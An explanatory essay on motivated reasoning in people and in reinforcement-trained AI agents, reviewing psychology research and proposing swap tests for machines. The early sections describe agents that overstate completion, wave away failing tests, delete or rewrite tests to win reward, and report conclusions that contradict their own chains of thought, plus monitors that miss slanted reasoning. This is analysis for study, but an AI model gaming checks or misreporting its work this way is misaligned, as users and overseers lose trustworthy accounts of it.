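# Motivated reasoning and self-critique in reinforcement-trained AI agents

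## What counts as motivated reasoning in a person or a machine

Motivated reasoning is reasoning that favours the conclusion the reasoner already prefers, beyond what the evidence warrants. Psychologists have studied it in people for decades, on topics from gun control to students' views of their own academic prospects. Developers now train artificial intelligence (AI) systems by rewarding them for results, so researchers ask whether those systems learn to reason in a similar way, and in particular whether they avoid considering how their own plans could fail.

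A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to write software by itself over many steps. Suppose a user asks one to add refunds to an online shop. After two hours, the agent runs the shop's automated tests, small programs that each check one piece of behaviour, and all but one pass. The failing test concerns the rounding of currency amounts. The agent writes that it never touched the rounding code, that tests of this kind often fail at random, and that the failure is therefore unrelated to its work. It reports the task complete without running the same test on the old version of the shop, which would have taken a minute and largely settled whether its changes caused the failure.

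This case is invented, but people who use such systems describe similar behaviour. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), a post from an AI safety organisation, describes systems that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly have not, mostly on larger and harder tasks. The post is based on one writer's experience and does not establish the cause. The agent in the shop may even be right, since many failing tests are unrelated to the latest change.

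The usual terms for the cause come from the psychologist Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), which distinguishes accuracy goals from directional goals. A person with an accuracy goal wants to reach the true conclusion, whatever it is, while a person with a directional goal wants to reach a particular one. In her account, both goals work by influencing which beliefs and strategies people apply to a problem. People with an accuracy goal use those they consider most appropriate, and people with a directional goal use those they consider most likely to yield the conclusion they want. An agent with an accuracy goal would run the test on the old code, because that check best separates the two possibilities. An agent with a directional goal would collect reasons for "unrelated" and stop there.

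Kunda argued that people accept a conclusion they want only if they can construct a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer. So the agent's message can sound reasonable, and each statement in it may be true, even though the selection of statements is slanted. A reasoner can also hold both goals at once. In *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, a review of the psychological research, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) treat the two goals as separate influences, each of which can be strong or weak. They follow the common practice of using "motivated reasoning" only for cases where the directional goal dominates.

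### The training behind such an agent

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next piece of text in a large body of human writing. This teaches it facts and how to code, as well as how people argue and make excuses. It can therefore produce text that reads like rationalisation (giving reasons for a conclusion that was reached on other grounds) before any reward has encouraged it to.

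Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes afterwards. The model attempts a task, a grader gives the attempt a score, called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make behaviour that preceded a high reward more likely. The grader can be a test suite, a person or another model, and on a hard-to-check task it often cannot distinguish good work from work that only looks good. The policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action in each situation. When a language model is trained with RL, the model itself is the policy.

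Some RL systems add a critic, a component that predicts how much reward is still to come. Training then uses the difference between the actual outcome and the prediction. If the critic predicted 0.6 and the attempt earned 1, the surplus of 0.4 strengthens the behaviour. If the attempt earned 0, the shortfall of 0.6 weakens it. This kind of critic only outputs a number, which makes it different from self-critique, where a model searches for faults in its own plan or work.

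A language model becomes an agent when it acts in a loop, where it issues a command, reads the result and chooses the next command. Many current models write a chain of thought before acting or answering, a text in which they work through the problem. Training changes this text even when the reward depends only on the final result, because it makes the reasoning that tended to come before high scores more likely. If graders had usually accepted messages about unrelated failures, training could have made the reasoning that leads to such messages more likely.

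### The swap test

Kunda defined a motive as any "wish, desire, or preference" about the outcome of a reasoning task, and she deliberately left aside how people represent such motives. For a machine, a functional definition is enough. An agent favours a conclusion if its reasoning changes when the favoured outcome changes but the evidence does not. This definition is circular unless an experimenter sets the favoured outcome from outside, through the reward or the instructions.

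Two copies of the coding agent could be given the same code, failing test and logs, but different graders. One grader rewards finished tasks, which makes it convenient to conclude that the failure is unrelated to the refund code. The other rewards each defect caught. Both copies then estimate the probability that the refund code caused the failure. If both answer 30%, there is no sign of motivated reasoning, even if 30% is badly wrong. If one answers 10% and the other 60%, their evidence cannot explain the gap, because it was the same. Kunda described the same idea in people, writing that they fail to realise they would probably draw on different beliefs if they had different goals, and might even justify opposite conclusions on different occasions.

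The comparison has to be about belief, because payoffs can properly change what an agent does. An agent that loses heavily by missing a defect has good reason to investigate for longer and to hold back its report over a weaker suspicion, but not to state a different probability once the evidence is in. The investigation itself is biased if the agent keeps searching while the answer is unwelcome and stops as soon as it becomes welcome.

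Psychologists have long run a version of this test on people. In the design known as Outcome Switching, researchers describe the same study to everyone but give some participants a result that suits their politics and others one that does not. *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) argues that switching the result often changes other things besides motivation, which undermines the conclusion that motivation caused the difference in participants' judgments. An obvious candidate is whether the result fits what participants already believed. People tend to believe what they would like to be true, so an unwelcome result is usually also surprising, and a careful person with no stake in the answer might examine a surprising result more closely. Hutmacher and colleagues call this the observational equivalence problem. They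 describe an attempt to get around it by Celniker and Ditto (2024), who asked participants separately whether a policy works and whether they support it, then had them judge the methods of a fictitious study, some without knowing its result. Both the belief and the preference contributed to the bias. Even so, a person may hold the belief because of the preference, so no questionnaire can fully separate the two.

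Machines are easier to test than people in one respect, because an experimenter can reward copies of the same model for opposite answers and compare them. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, came close to this by training copies toward opposite preferences. Prior beliefs remain a problem, though. An agent may have worked through thousands of tasks in which failing tests really were unrelated to its changes. Its low estimate of the chance that a new failure is related may then be a sensible prior learned from those tasks. A convincing comparison therefore gives both copies the same facts and varies only which answer is rewarded. Most evidence about trained models falls somewhat short of that standard, and the main question about each experiment is how far.

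Another objection to applying the concept to machines rests on a view, reported by Hutmacher and colleagues, that specific goals trigger motivated reasoning in people only to the extent that they touch the self-concept. If so, an agent with no self-image to protect would lack the human phenomenon, whatever the result of a swap test. The reviewers leave the question open and point to experiments in which a comparable bias appears in abstract learning tasks unrelated to the self. For someone deciding whether to trust the agent's account of a failing test, the functional pattern matters more than how closely it resembles the human one.

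### Failures that look the same from outside

An honest error stays the same when the agent's incentive is swapped. Suppose the agent runs the failing test on the old code, where a leftover file makes it fail too, and concludes that its own change did not cause the failure. The conclusion is wrong, but the reasoning is not motivated, because a copy rewarded for finding defects would conclude the same thing from the same output.

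Lack of skill works in much the same way. An agent that cannot trace the path from the refund page to the rounding code will miss the connection whichever answer is rewarded. But lack of skill may also make motivated reasoning more likely, because more of the evidence is ambiguous to a weak agent, and Hutmacher and colleagues note that motivated reasoning in people seems especially common where information is ambiguous.

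A lying agent reports something it does not believe. For example, its chain of thought may attribute a failure to its own change while its message to the user calls the failure unrelated. Swapping which conclusion is rewarded would change the message but not the agent's private estimate, so a swap test on final reports alone cannot distinguish a liar from a motivated reasoner. The experimenter needs separate evidence of what the agent believes, such as its chain of thought or its choices when it has to act on the estimate.

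A chain of thought is faithful to the degree that it reflects what actually produced the answer. Suppose a comment in the test file, "known to fail at month end", tipped the agent toward "unrelated", and the agent then wrote an argument about separate modules without mentioning the comment. The text would be unfaithful, but nothing would show that the agent favoured an answer. Howe and Carroll write that faithfulness concerns whether a model "says what it thinks", and motivated reasoning whether it "thinks what it wants to think". They treat the two as independent, so a model can fail on either count without failing on the other. They are concerned with chains of thought that are both faithful and motivated. A monitor, meaning a person or a second model that reads the text for signs of trouble, would then find an accurate record of slanted reasoning that contains no admission of the slant.

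In practice, slanted reasoning is harder to separate from reasoning that misreports how the answer was produced. If the network has settled on "unrelated" before it writes anything, the text that follows is a rationalisation, so it is both slanted and a poor record of what produced the answer. Howe and Carroll, following Kunda, define motivated reasoning as working toward a desired outcome, for example by playing up the reasons for it and playing down the reasons against it. Their definition covers both rationalisation and slanted reasoning that helps produce the answer. A reader who has only the text often can't tell which of these occurred.

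Reward hacking means obtaining reward in a way the designers did not intend. For example, an agent might delete a failing test or rewrite it so that it always passes. The agent may do this with entirely accurate beliefs about the bug, so motivated reasoning is in question only if it also argues, say, that the test was obsolete and should be deleted.

### Confidence, and optimism without a motive

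Motivated reasoning is most often confused with overconfidence, which it can cause but which also has many other causes. An agent is overconfident if it assigns a 95% probability to its refund code being correct but is right in only seven out of ten such cases. It may have favoured the conclusion that the code worked, or it may have misjudged its own skill.

Two properties of a set of estimates need separate names. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to successes than to failures, whatever the average level. Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks and succeed at six:

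- Agent A puts 60% on every task. Its calibration is perfect and its discrimination is nil.
- Agent B puts 95% on the six successes and 85% on the four failures. Its discrimination is perfect, but it claims 91% on average and achieves 60%.

Agent B is more useful than Agent A to people who know Agent B's record, because they can lower its numbers and still see which tasks to check. No adjustment to Agent A's numbers will show them that. An agent that never considers how its plans could fail might do badly on both counts, because it would lack the information needed to distinguish fragile plans from sound ones.

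Optimism can also arise without a motive, even when every estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that when a decision maker picks the option with the highest estimated value, that option will on average turn out worse than estimated. Suppose the agent sketches ten equally good plans for building the refund feature. Its estimate for plan i is Vᵢ = μ + εᵢ, where μ is the true value and the errors εᵢ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Since μ is the same for every plan, the agent picks the plan with the largest error. The largest of ten such draws averages about 1.54, so the agent overrates its chosen plan by about 1.54 on average.

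The overrating grows with the number of options. It is 0.85 with three equal plans, and *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an explanatory post, gives about two standard deviations for thirty. Shared errors reduce the overrating because they shift every plan's estimate equally. If the errors for the ten plans have a correlation of 0.5, it falls from 1.54 to about 1.09. Real differences between the plans also reduce it, though slowly. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to one of the original paper's figures, give results for three options. When the true values are one unit apart, the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time but still overrates the chosen one by 0.54. When they are three units apart, the overrating falls to 0.07.

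Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction that treats each estimate as a noisy measurement and pulls it toward what one expected beforehand. If the true values of plans vary around a mean m with variance τ², and the errors have variance σ², an estimate V is corrected to m + (V − m) × τ²/(τ² + σ²). When the two variances are equal, the correction halves a plan's apparent advantage. When all the plans are equally good, τ² is zero and the advantage disappears. Specialists often do not correct for the selection effect. Of the 55 papers on data-driven decisions that Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) found in the past decade of *Management Science*, 53 relied on an evaluation method known to give over-optimistic results through the closely related winner's curse.

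The curse can also distort a careless swap test. If one agent picks the best-looking of ten equal plans and another picks the worst-looking, the first will overrate its choice by 1.54 and the second will underrate its choice by the same amount. This looks just like motivated reasoning, even though both agents' estimates are unbiased. The experimenter can avoid this by fixing one plan in advance for both agents to rate. Another check is to get a second estimate of the winning plan with independent errors. If selection alone caused the optimism, the second estimate will on average fall back to the true value, but it should stay high if the agent favours the plan it has chosen.

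## How people treat evidence for and against what they want to believe

Kunda separated accuracy goals from directional goals and also proposed how a favoured conclusion shapes reasoning. Much of the research on people relates to some part of that proposal. For example, someone who wants to believe they will do well at university searches memory for support and recalls more past successes than failures. They may then construct a theory to support the belief, such as that outgoing people like them do well in seminars. The bias lies in the search, but it is limited because people need a justification that would satisfy an outsider and give up the conclusion if they can't construct one.

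The most direct evidence that Kunda cites for a biased search comes from Sanitioso, Kunda and Fong (1990). They led some participants to see introversion as desirable and others to see extraversion as desirable, then asked them for memories that showed where they stood on the trait. Participants led to value introversion recalled introverted memories first and recalled more of them. In another study, such participants were also faster to recall introverted memories and slower to recall extraverted ones. The experimenters chose which trait each group would value, so this comes closer to a swap test than most research on political beliefs does. The evidence isn't conclusive, since praise of introversion may bring introverted memories to mind whether or not anyone wants to be an introvert.

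The same research suggests that motivation can change people's beliefs only to a limited extent. When experimenters selected extraverts and introverts in advance, both groups shifted toward the trait they had been led to value, but the extraverts still rated themselves as considerably more extraverted than the introverts did. In an experiment by Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), people who had agreed to describe a boring task as "very enjoyable" later rated it at only 1.35 on a scale that ran up to 5, compared with a starting attitude of about −0.45. Kunda inferred that people consult their real opinions and can only adjust them slightly. She called this evidence indirect because the experiments measured people's final opinions and not how they reached them.

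### When people stop looking

Arie Kruglanski and his colleagues held the slightly different view that people with different goals reason in much the same way but stop at different points. Peter Ditto and David Lopez tested something close to this in *Motivated Skepticism* (1992). In *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, Decision Science News quotes the psychologist Dan Gilbert's description of the procedure. Ditto and Lopez told participants they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency, and each participant put a drop of saliva on a test strip. Some believed the strip would turn green if they had the deficiency, and others believed it would turn green if they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. People who hoped for green waited longer before accepting the result.

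In another of their experiments, participants judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards with unflattering information, and could stop once they had made up their minds. Those who liked the student kept turning cards, looking for something nice to say, while those who disliked him stopped after a few (Gilbert, quoted in Decision Science News).

Edwards and Smith (1996) described it as widely accepted that people examine arguments more closely when the arguments conflict with what they already think. That claim is about prior beliefs rather than wishes, and the saliva test shows why the difference matters. If 5% of people have the deficiency and the strip is right 90% of the time, someone who gets the unwelcome result still has a 68% chance of being healthy, so it makes sense to wait or test again. Someone who gets the welcome result has a more than 99% chance of being healthy,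 and has little to gain from checking. A person with no feelings about their health would therefore show the same pattern. Ditto and Lopez's experiments are good evidence that people scrutinise unwelcome results more, but weaker evidence that they do so because the results are unwelcome.

### Same evidence, different prior beliefs

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand's objection to the Outcome Switching design generalises this problem. Suppose Anna thinks it 80% likely that a gun law reduces crime, and Ben thinks it 20% likely. Neither cares about the answer. Both read a study reporting that the law works, which they initially consider equally likely to be sound or worthless. A sound study reports the truth 90% of the time, and a worthless one does so 50% of the time.

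For Anna, the chance that a sound study would report "works" is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. A worthless study would do so half the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the study is sound is 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.50), or about 60%. For Ben, the chance that a sound study would report "works" is only 0.26, and the same calculation gives about 34%. If the study had reported the opposite result, Anna's figure would have been about 34% and Ben's about 60%.

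| | Anna | Ben |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law works, before reading | 80% | 20% |
| Study is sound, if it reports "works" | 60% | 34% |
| Study is sound, if it reports "does not work" | 34% | 60% |
| Law works, after a report of "works" | 90% | 37% |
| Law works, after a report of "does not work" | 63% | 10% |

An experimenter comparing the middle rows would see two partisans praise a study's methods when the study suits them and criticise the same methods when it doesn't. Many classic demonstrations of motivated reasoning have this form, but such ratings alone can't establish a motive.

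A better design assigns the preference at random, as international debating competitions do when they assign teams to sides of a motion. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed debaters there and found that their factual beliefs shifted toward their assigned side and that they became more confident in its case. The effects were smaller than in the laboratory. Debaters also see more arguments for their own side as they prepare, but an unbiased reasoner would allow for that. This result is harder to explain by prior beliefs than the other human evidence in this section.

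### Political conclusions and skill with numbers

The legal scholar Dan Kahan argued that careful thinkers are no less prone to motivated reasoning. Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* includes his claim that goals can unconsciously steer systematic analysis as well as gut reactions. His best-known evidence comes from an experiment he ran with Peters, Dawson and Slovic on about 1,100 Americans, *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017).

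Kahan and his colleagues showed participants a small table of results for a skin cream. Among patients who used it, 223 improved and 75 got worse, and among those who did not, 107 improved and 21 got worse. Users improved less often than non-users (75% compared with 84%), although the large number 223 makes the cream look effective. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as crime figures for cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns. The researchers switched the labels so that the correct answer favoured the ban for some people and counted against it for others. People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream problem than people who were not. On the gun problem, they did better mainly when the correct answer suited their politics, so the political gap was wider among them than among people who were bad with numbers. The researchers took this to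 mean that numerate people use their skill selectively, looking past the tempting first answer when they dislike it.

The finding has not held up well, though it became popular as proof that intelligence makes people better at fooling themselves. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson and colleagues, 2021) failed to reproduce the wider gap among numerate people. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large probability sample of Americans. These results count against the claim that skill makes the bias worse, but they don't settle whether people at every level of skill have a political bias. Even the basic gap might reflect people's prior beliefs rather than what they want to believe.

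### Good news and bad news about the future

The dispute over prior beliefs has been most technical in research on optimism. *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality* (Sharot, Korn and Dolan, 2011) reported that people revise their beliefs more after good news than after bad. In the task used in this research, participants estimate their own chance of suffering each of 80 misfortunes, such as robbery or a serious illness. They then see how common each misfortune is among people like them, and later estimate their own chance again. Researchers count the figure participants see as good news if it is lower than their first estimate and as bad news if it is higher.

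Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016), in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating*, argued that this scoring can make unbiased people appear biased. Someone who lives in a safe area might put their own risk of robbery at 10% and the average risk at 40%, then learn that the average is 30%. The task counts this as bad news because 30% is more than 10%, but the person has learned that robbery is rarer than they thought. The rational response can be calculated by converting each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p). The person's original odds were one sixth of those they assumed for the average person (0.11 against 0.67). If they still consider themselves that much safer, their new odds should be one sixth of 0.43, which corresponds to a risk of 6.7%. They should therefore lower their estimate, but the task would count this as ignoring bad news.

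Shah and colleagues analysed five experiments with several methods, each of which they considered imperfect, and found no optimistic updating. They also tested pleasant events, for which the good news is that the event is more common than one thought, rather than less common. A real optimist should respond strongly to that news, while a statistical artefact of rare events should produce apparent pessimism, which is what they found.

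Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, replied on each point. Two earlier studies had asked participants to estimate the average risk as well as their own, reclassified the trials using those estimates, and still found the bias. Garrett and Sharot argued that the reversal for pleasant events came from Shah and colleagues' choice of events, most of which were rare. They simulated participants who had no preferences about the events, started from a random estimate, and moved a random part of the way toward the true figure. When most events are rare, overestimates are on average further from the true figure than underestimates, so they change more. Every simulated experiment showed significant "optimism" about misfortunes and significant "pessimism" about pleasant events.

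They then ran a new study of 142 people, using everyday events whose frequencies centred on 50%. For unpleasant events, participants moved 10.66 percentage points toward the true figure after good news and 6.62 after bad news. For pleasant events, they moved 8.71 points after good news and 7.79 after bad. Both differences were statistically significant, but the one for pleasant events was less than a percentage point. As is usual with this task, the study excluded people with signs of depression, who made up more than a quarter of those recruited, so the results concern only people without such signs.

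Neutral events offer a better test of whether asymmetric updating needs a motive, because nobody has a reason to prefer one answer. Burton and colleagues (2022), in *Optimism where there is none*, reported asymmetric updating for such events too, which would suggest that it needs no motive. Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, reran the test on 100 people with a different scale and set of events and found no asymmetry (p = 0.74). Their further argument that Burton and colleagues' own data did not support the claim is too strong, given the figures they report. In the pooled data of 500 people, one of the four alternative measures showed a clear asymmetry (p = 0.001), and the other three narrowly missed the usual threshold of 0.05, at 0.06 or 0.07.

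Other groups have not settled the matter. Kuzmanovic and Rigoux (2017), in *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating*, found that a Bayesian model with an optimistic bias fitted people's revisions better than one without it. *Belief updating*, a laboratory experiment on purely financial outcomes, gave participants the prior probabilities, which removes most of the doubt about what they believed beforehand. On average they updated close to Bayes' rule and showed no sign of favouring good news. The asymmetry may therefore be limited to beliefs about one's own life or abilities. Discover's *The Myth of the Optimism Bias?* suggested that the two camps design an experiment together, but they again worked separately on the 2022 and 2023 papers. On present evidence, optimistic updating is probably real in some settings, but small and sensitive to the choice of events.

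### Why people might reason this way

If people's wishes do distort their beliefs, there must be some reason why this tendency is so common despite the errors it causes. The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others more convincingly. For example, a seller who sincerely overrates a used car has no lie to hide. If Trivers is right, bias should appear when someone has an audience to persuade, as it did among the debaters.

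Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber also start from persuasion, but their account doesn't require self-deception. In their view, people evolved the ability to reason mainly to exchange arguments. People readily produce reasons for their own side and leave it to opponents to find the faults. This works well enough when there is an opponent, but a person who reasons alone has nobody to correct their one-sided arguments. The debaters' results also fit this account, since each debater had an audience and a side to defend.

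Another view is that people hold pleasant beliefs because it feels good to hold them. Experiments on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having acted against one's own convictions, give this some support. People who have freely done something that reflects badly on them tend to change their attitudes to match what they did. Kunda cites research by Steele and Liu (1983) in which this change disappeared once participants had another way to boost their self-image. Garrett and Sharot add that optimism may reduce stress and encourage exploration, but may also lead people to prepare poorly for natural disasters and neglect their health.

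Rigoli (2026), in *Bayes or Pascal?*, turns the idea that beliefs have payoffs into a mathematical model. In the model, the mind calculates the probability of each hypothesis by Bayes' rule, then unconsciously chooses what to believe as it would choose a bet, by comparing expected values. In his example, a person's evidence gives climate change a probability of only 20%. Believing in it is worth 10 if it is true and 2 if it is false, so the expected value is 10 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6. If believing that it is a hoax has an expected value of 2, the person comes to believe in climate change despite their evidence, and the difference of 1.6 is their confidence. Motives enter the model through the values assigned to beliefs, but a researcher who can choose those values freely can fit almost any belief, so the model needs independent measurements of what people stand to gain.

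The remaining explanations treat the bias as a by-product. Zhou, Guo and Yu, in *Devaluation of Unchosen Options*, trace over-optimistic expectations to people devaluing the options they passed over. *Choice explains positivity and confirmation bias* summarises four experiments that measured how far people moved their estimates after each outcome. People gave more weight to outcomes that confirmed the choice, but only when they, rather than the experimenter, had made it. The size of the available rewards made no difference. This suggests that commitment to a choice is enough to bias learning, even in a simple task with little at stake for anyone's self-image. The researcher Steven Byrnes proposes that, as a side effect, the signal that steers people away from bad plans also steers them away from unpleasant thoughts.

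These explanations are compatible, and few experiments distinguish between them. Rigoli calls the more basic debate over whether motivation affects belief at all "far from settled", though he finds the evidence that it does compelling. Hutmacher and colleagues think the field needs a better grasp of its existing concepts more than it needs new theories.

### What reduces the bias

Accountability has the longest record as a way to reduce bias. In studies that Kunda reviewed, people who expected to justify their judgments to others relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes, and their probability estimates were less influenced by an arbitrary starting number. In one study by Tetlock and Kim (1987), they also predicted other people's answers to a personality test more accurately and with less overconfidence. The expectation helped only when people had it before they saw the evidence.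 Learning of it afterwards, but before giving their judgment, had no effect, presumably because they had already taken in the evidence carelessly.

The participants in these studies had no reason to prefer one conclusion over another. The studies therefore show that accountability reduces hasty thinking, but its effect on wishful thinking remains largely untested. Accountability can also make judgments worse. Tetlock and Boettger (1989) found that accountable people were more likely to moderate their predictions in response to irrelevant details, apparently because they thought harder and tried to use all the information they were given. Kunda concluded that the motivation to be accurate helps only people who have a better method available and recognise it as better.

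A personal stake in being right has mixed effects. Harkness, DeBono and Borgida (1985) asked women to work out what influenced a man's decisions about whom to date. Those who expected to go out with him used more accurate and more complex strategies. Berscheid and colleagues (1976) had people watch a discussion among three strangers, one of whom they expected to date. The participants paid more attention to that person and remembered more, but they also liked that person better. Kunda suggests that they wanted to know what their date was like, which made them attentive, but also wanted the date to be nice, which biased their conclusions. On this reading, people think more carefully when an error would affect them immediately, but this may not remove the bias while they still hope for a particular answer.

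Paying people for accuracy has not reliably corrected bias either. Kunda lists several studies in which incentives or appeals to be accurate failed to remove a bias, mostly where people lacked a better method. The debaters' shift toward their assigned side persisted after an hour-long exchange of arguments and when the reward for accurate answers was increased tenfold. Because the debaters' preferences were randomly assigned, this is better evidence about motivated reasoning than the older accountability studies.

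Some people also see nothing wrong with believing something the evidence doesn't support. *Reconciling scientific and commonsense values to improve reasoning* (Cusimano and Lombrozo, 2021) reviews experiments in which participants judged what others ought to believe. Many said that a newlywed should believe he has no chance of divorce, even though they agreed that his evidence pointed to a high chance. Their recommendations also depended on the stage of a decision. They thought that someone deciding whether to open a small business should judge its chances accurately, but that someone who has already opened one should be overconfident. People who value considering evidence against their own views tend to make more accurate predictions, but this is a correlation, and lessons in good reasoning rarely carry over to new topics.

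## How people search for flaws in their own plans

People making a plan have a practical reason to look for flaws in it, because they can still fix the ones they find early. But they tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take, even when they know that similar tasks overran. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. *Backward planning*, a paper on one way to reduce it, cites demonstrations with personal, academic and work-related tasks.

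Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, telephoned 37 students who were close to finishing an honours thesis and asked when they would submit it. The 33 who finished during the study had predicted 34 days on average and took 55.5. Fewer than a third of the whole group met their best estimate. The researchers also asked when the students would submit if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and about half missed that date too.

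The students' predictions were too early on average, but those who predicted a later date generally finished later (a correlation of 0.77). In a second study, of smaller tasks such as essays and bicycle repairs, students were on average 74% certain of finishing their academic projects by the time they predicted, but only 37% did. Buehler and colleagues told some of these students in advance that they would check how accurate their predictions were. This made no difference, so the students probably weren't just trying to look efficient.

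### What planners think about

Buehler and colleagues left students alone with a tape recorder and asked them to say every thought aloud while making predictions. On average, 71% of a student's thoughts were about how the work would go ("I'll start it Tuesday"), and only 3% were about problems that might arise. Another 6% were about past successes and 1% about past problems.

At least two explanations could account for why so few of the thoughts concerned obstacles. People plan a task by working out the steps that lead to its completion, and obstacles aren't among those steps, so people may never think of them. Or they may begin to think of an obstacle, find it unpleasant and turn to something else. Only the second explanation involves a motive, and the recordings can't distinguish the two because people would leave obstacles unmentioned in either case. The recordings were also incomplete.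 In the next experiment, people with later deadlines predicted later finishing times, but hardly anyone mentioned the deadline when listing their thoughts.

That experiment used a one-hour computer tutorial, which students had to complete within one or two weeks. Before predicting when they would finish, some students recalled when they had finished similar assignments. A second group also described how, given that history, they might finish this one at their usual time. A third group predicted without either prompt. In a final study, observers predicted when students from this unprompted group would finish. Each observer saw one student's prediction, along with that student's thoughts, past record or both.

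| | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by predicted time | Average size of error (days) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planners, no prompt | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% | 1.8 |
| Planners who recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38% | 2.0 |
| Planners who linked the past to this task | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60% | 1.9 |
| Observers | 8.5 | 6.8 | 68% | 2.7 |

Recalling the past did little by itself to reduce optimism. Students could acknowledge that they usually finished about a day before the deadline and then predict that this time they would finish much earlier. Linking the past to the present task removed the optimism, but the predictions were no more accurate, because too many were now later than the actual finish instead of earlier. As with the worst-case dates for the theses, students became more cautious but no better at telling which tasks would overrun.

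The observers thought much more about what could go wrong. Among those who saw only the planner's own thoughts, 59% mentioned possible problems, compared with 10% of the planners. So people can easily think of obstacles to someone else's plan. But the observers were too pessimistic, and predicted finishing times that were on average 1.7 days too late.

The planners and observers differed in more than their wishes, so this gap between them may not be the sign of wishful thinking it is often taken to be. The planners were working out how to do the task, while the observers were judging whether somebody else's prediction was credible. Buehler and colleagues suggest that judging a prediction may itself lead people to consider obstacles. A better test would pay some observers if the planner finished early, so that they shared the planner's wish without having to make the plan. The researchers'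 best evidence of a motive is that students attributed their own past lateness to more temporary and specific causes than they did a friend's. But the students chose which episodes to describe and may have picked unusual ones.

### Stopping at a large loss

*Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012) tested more directly whether an unpleasant prospect makes people stop thinking ahead. Participants moved between six boxes on a screen by pressing one of two keys. Each move won or lost a known amount, and participants had to plan the sequence of two to eight moves with the highest total. Most moves won or lost 20, but one won 140 and a few lost 70, 100 or 140, depending on the participant's group.

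One three-move problem had eight possible routes. The diagram shows the best route on each side for the group whose large loss was 70.

```
         ┌── −70 ── −20 ── +140    total +50
start ───┤
         └── −20 ── +20 ── −20     total −20
```

The upper route is better by 70, but a person who stops thinking at the first loss compares −70 with −20 and takes the lower route. Huys and colleagues call this pruning, because the person cuts off a branch of the decision tree without examining the rest of it. In simplified form, their model values a move at r + (1 − γ) × V, where r is the immediate gain or loss, V is the value of the best continuation, and γ is the probability that the person stops there. In the diagram, V after the large loss is 120. If γ is 0.8, the upper route seems to be worth −70 + 0.2 × 120 = −46, so the person takes the lower one. If the person can stop only at the large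 loss, they prefer the lower route once γ exceeds about 0.58.

Participants in this group could solve the problem in the diagram, and usually took the upper route. But when the same three moves came at the end of a five-move problem, they tended to avoid the loss and so missed the gain that followed it. A simple dislike of losing 70 would have affected both versions.

Longer problems are also harder in general, so the researchers compared several models of participants' choices. A model in which people examine every route to the end predicted 77% of choices. Adding a constant chance of stopping after any move improved the fit, and adding a separate chance of stopping after a large loss improved it further. The best model, which also included a learned attraction to boxes that had usually led to rewards, predicted 91%. The researchers penalised models for extra complexity, and they still found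 pruning after accounting for loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains.

Pruning can be a sensible way to save effort. Nobody can examine every line of play in chess, and it is reasonable to skip one that starts with a disaster. In the diagram, cutting the upper branch nearly halves the work. The researchers could distinguish sensible pruning from a reflex because pruning affected people's totals differently in the three groups. With a large loss of 140, the upper route also totals −20, and throughout the task an equally good route avoided large losses. With a loss of 100, pruning sometimes led to a worse total, and with a loss of 70 it did more harm. People who were pruning sensibly should have pruned less as the harm increased. Instead, a single set of pruning tendencies fitted all three groups better than separate ones did, once the model was penalised for complexity.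 Huys and colleagues compare this to pigeons that keep pecking at a light that signals food even when pecking it cancels the food. Still, a fixed habit might serve people well outside the laboratory, if large losses there seldom lead to larger gains.

The implications of pruning for flaws in a favoured plan are less clear. The participants saw the loss and rejected the route that contained it, whereas a wishful planner overlooks the loss and keeps the plan. Pruning could make someone overlook a flaw only if the search stopped before reaching it, and the losses in this task were easy to see. Pruning is more relevant to what happens after someone has thought of a possible failure. For example, a builder who stops thinking at "the supplier goes bankrupt" does not go on to choose a second supplier.

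### Unwelcome thoughts that persist

People often avoid unpleasant thoughts, but anxious people can readily imagine things going wrong. Steven Byrnes, whose account of bias emphasizes this avoidance, gives an example in *Valence & Beliefs*. A parent whose child has missed a curfew stands at the window imagining an injury, then an arrest, then a murder. The parent thinks of these possibilities quickly and without prompting, and wants none of them to be true. Byrnes accepts that this is a counterexample to his claim that people brainstorm easily only about outcomes they want, and suggests that anxiety holds the parent's attention involuntarily.

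The example is a familiar experience, not a study, but it is enough to rule out the simplest avoidance account, in which people think about something less the more unpleasant it is. A workable account has to explain when people can turn away from an unpleasant thought and when they can't. Nothing forced the thesis students to think about delays, but the empty driveway reminds the parent that something may be wrong. If this difference is what matters, people will neglect remote or vague failures most.

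A person can worry constantly about a plan failing and still miss the likely way it will fail. The possibilities on the parent's list grow more frightening but no more likely, and none of them helps to find the child.

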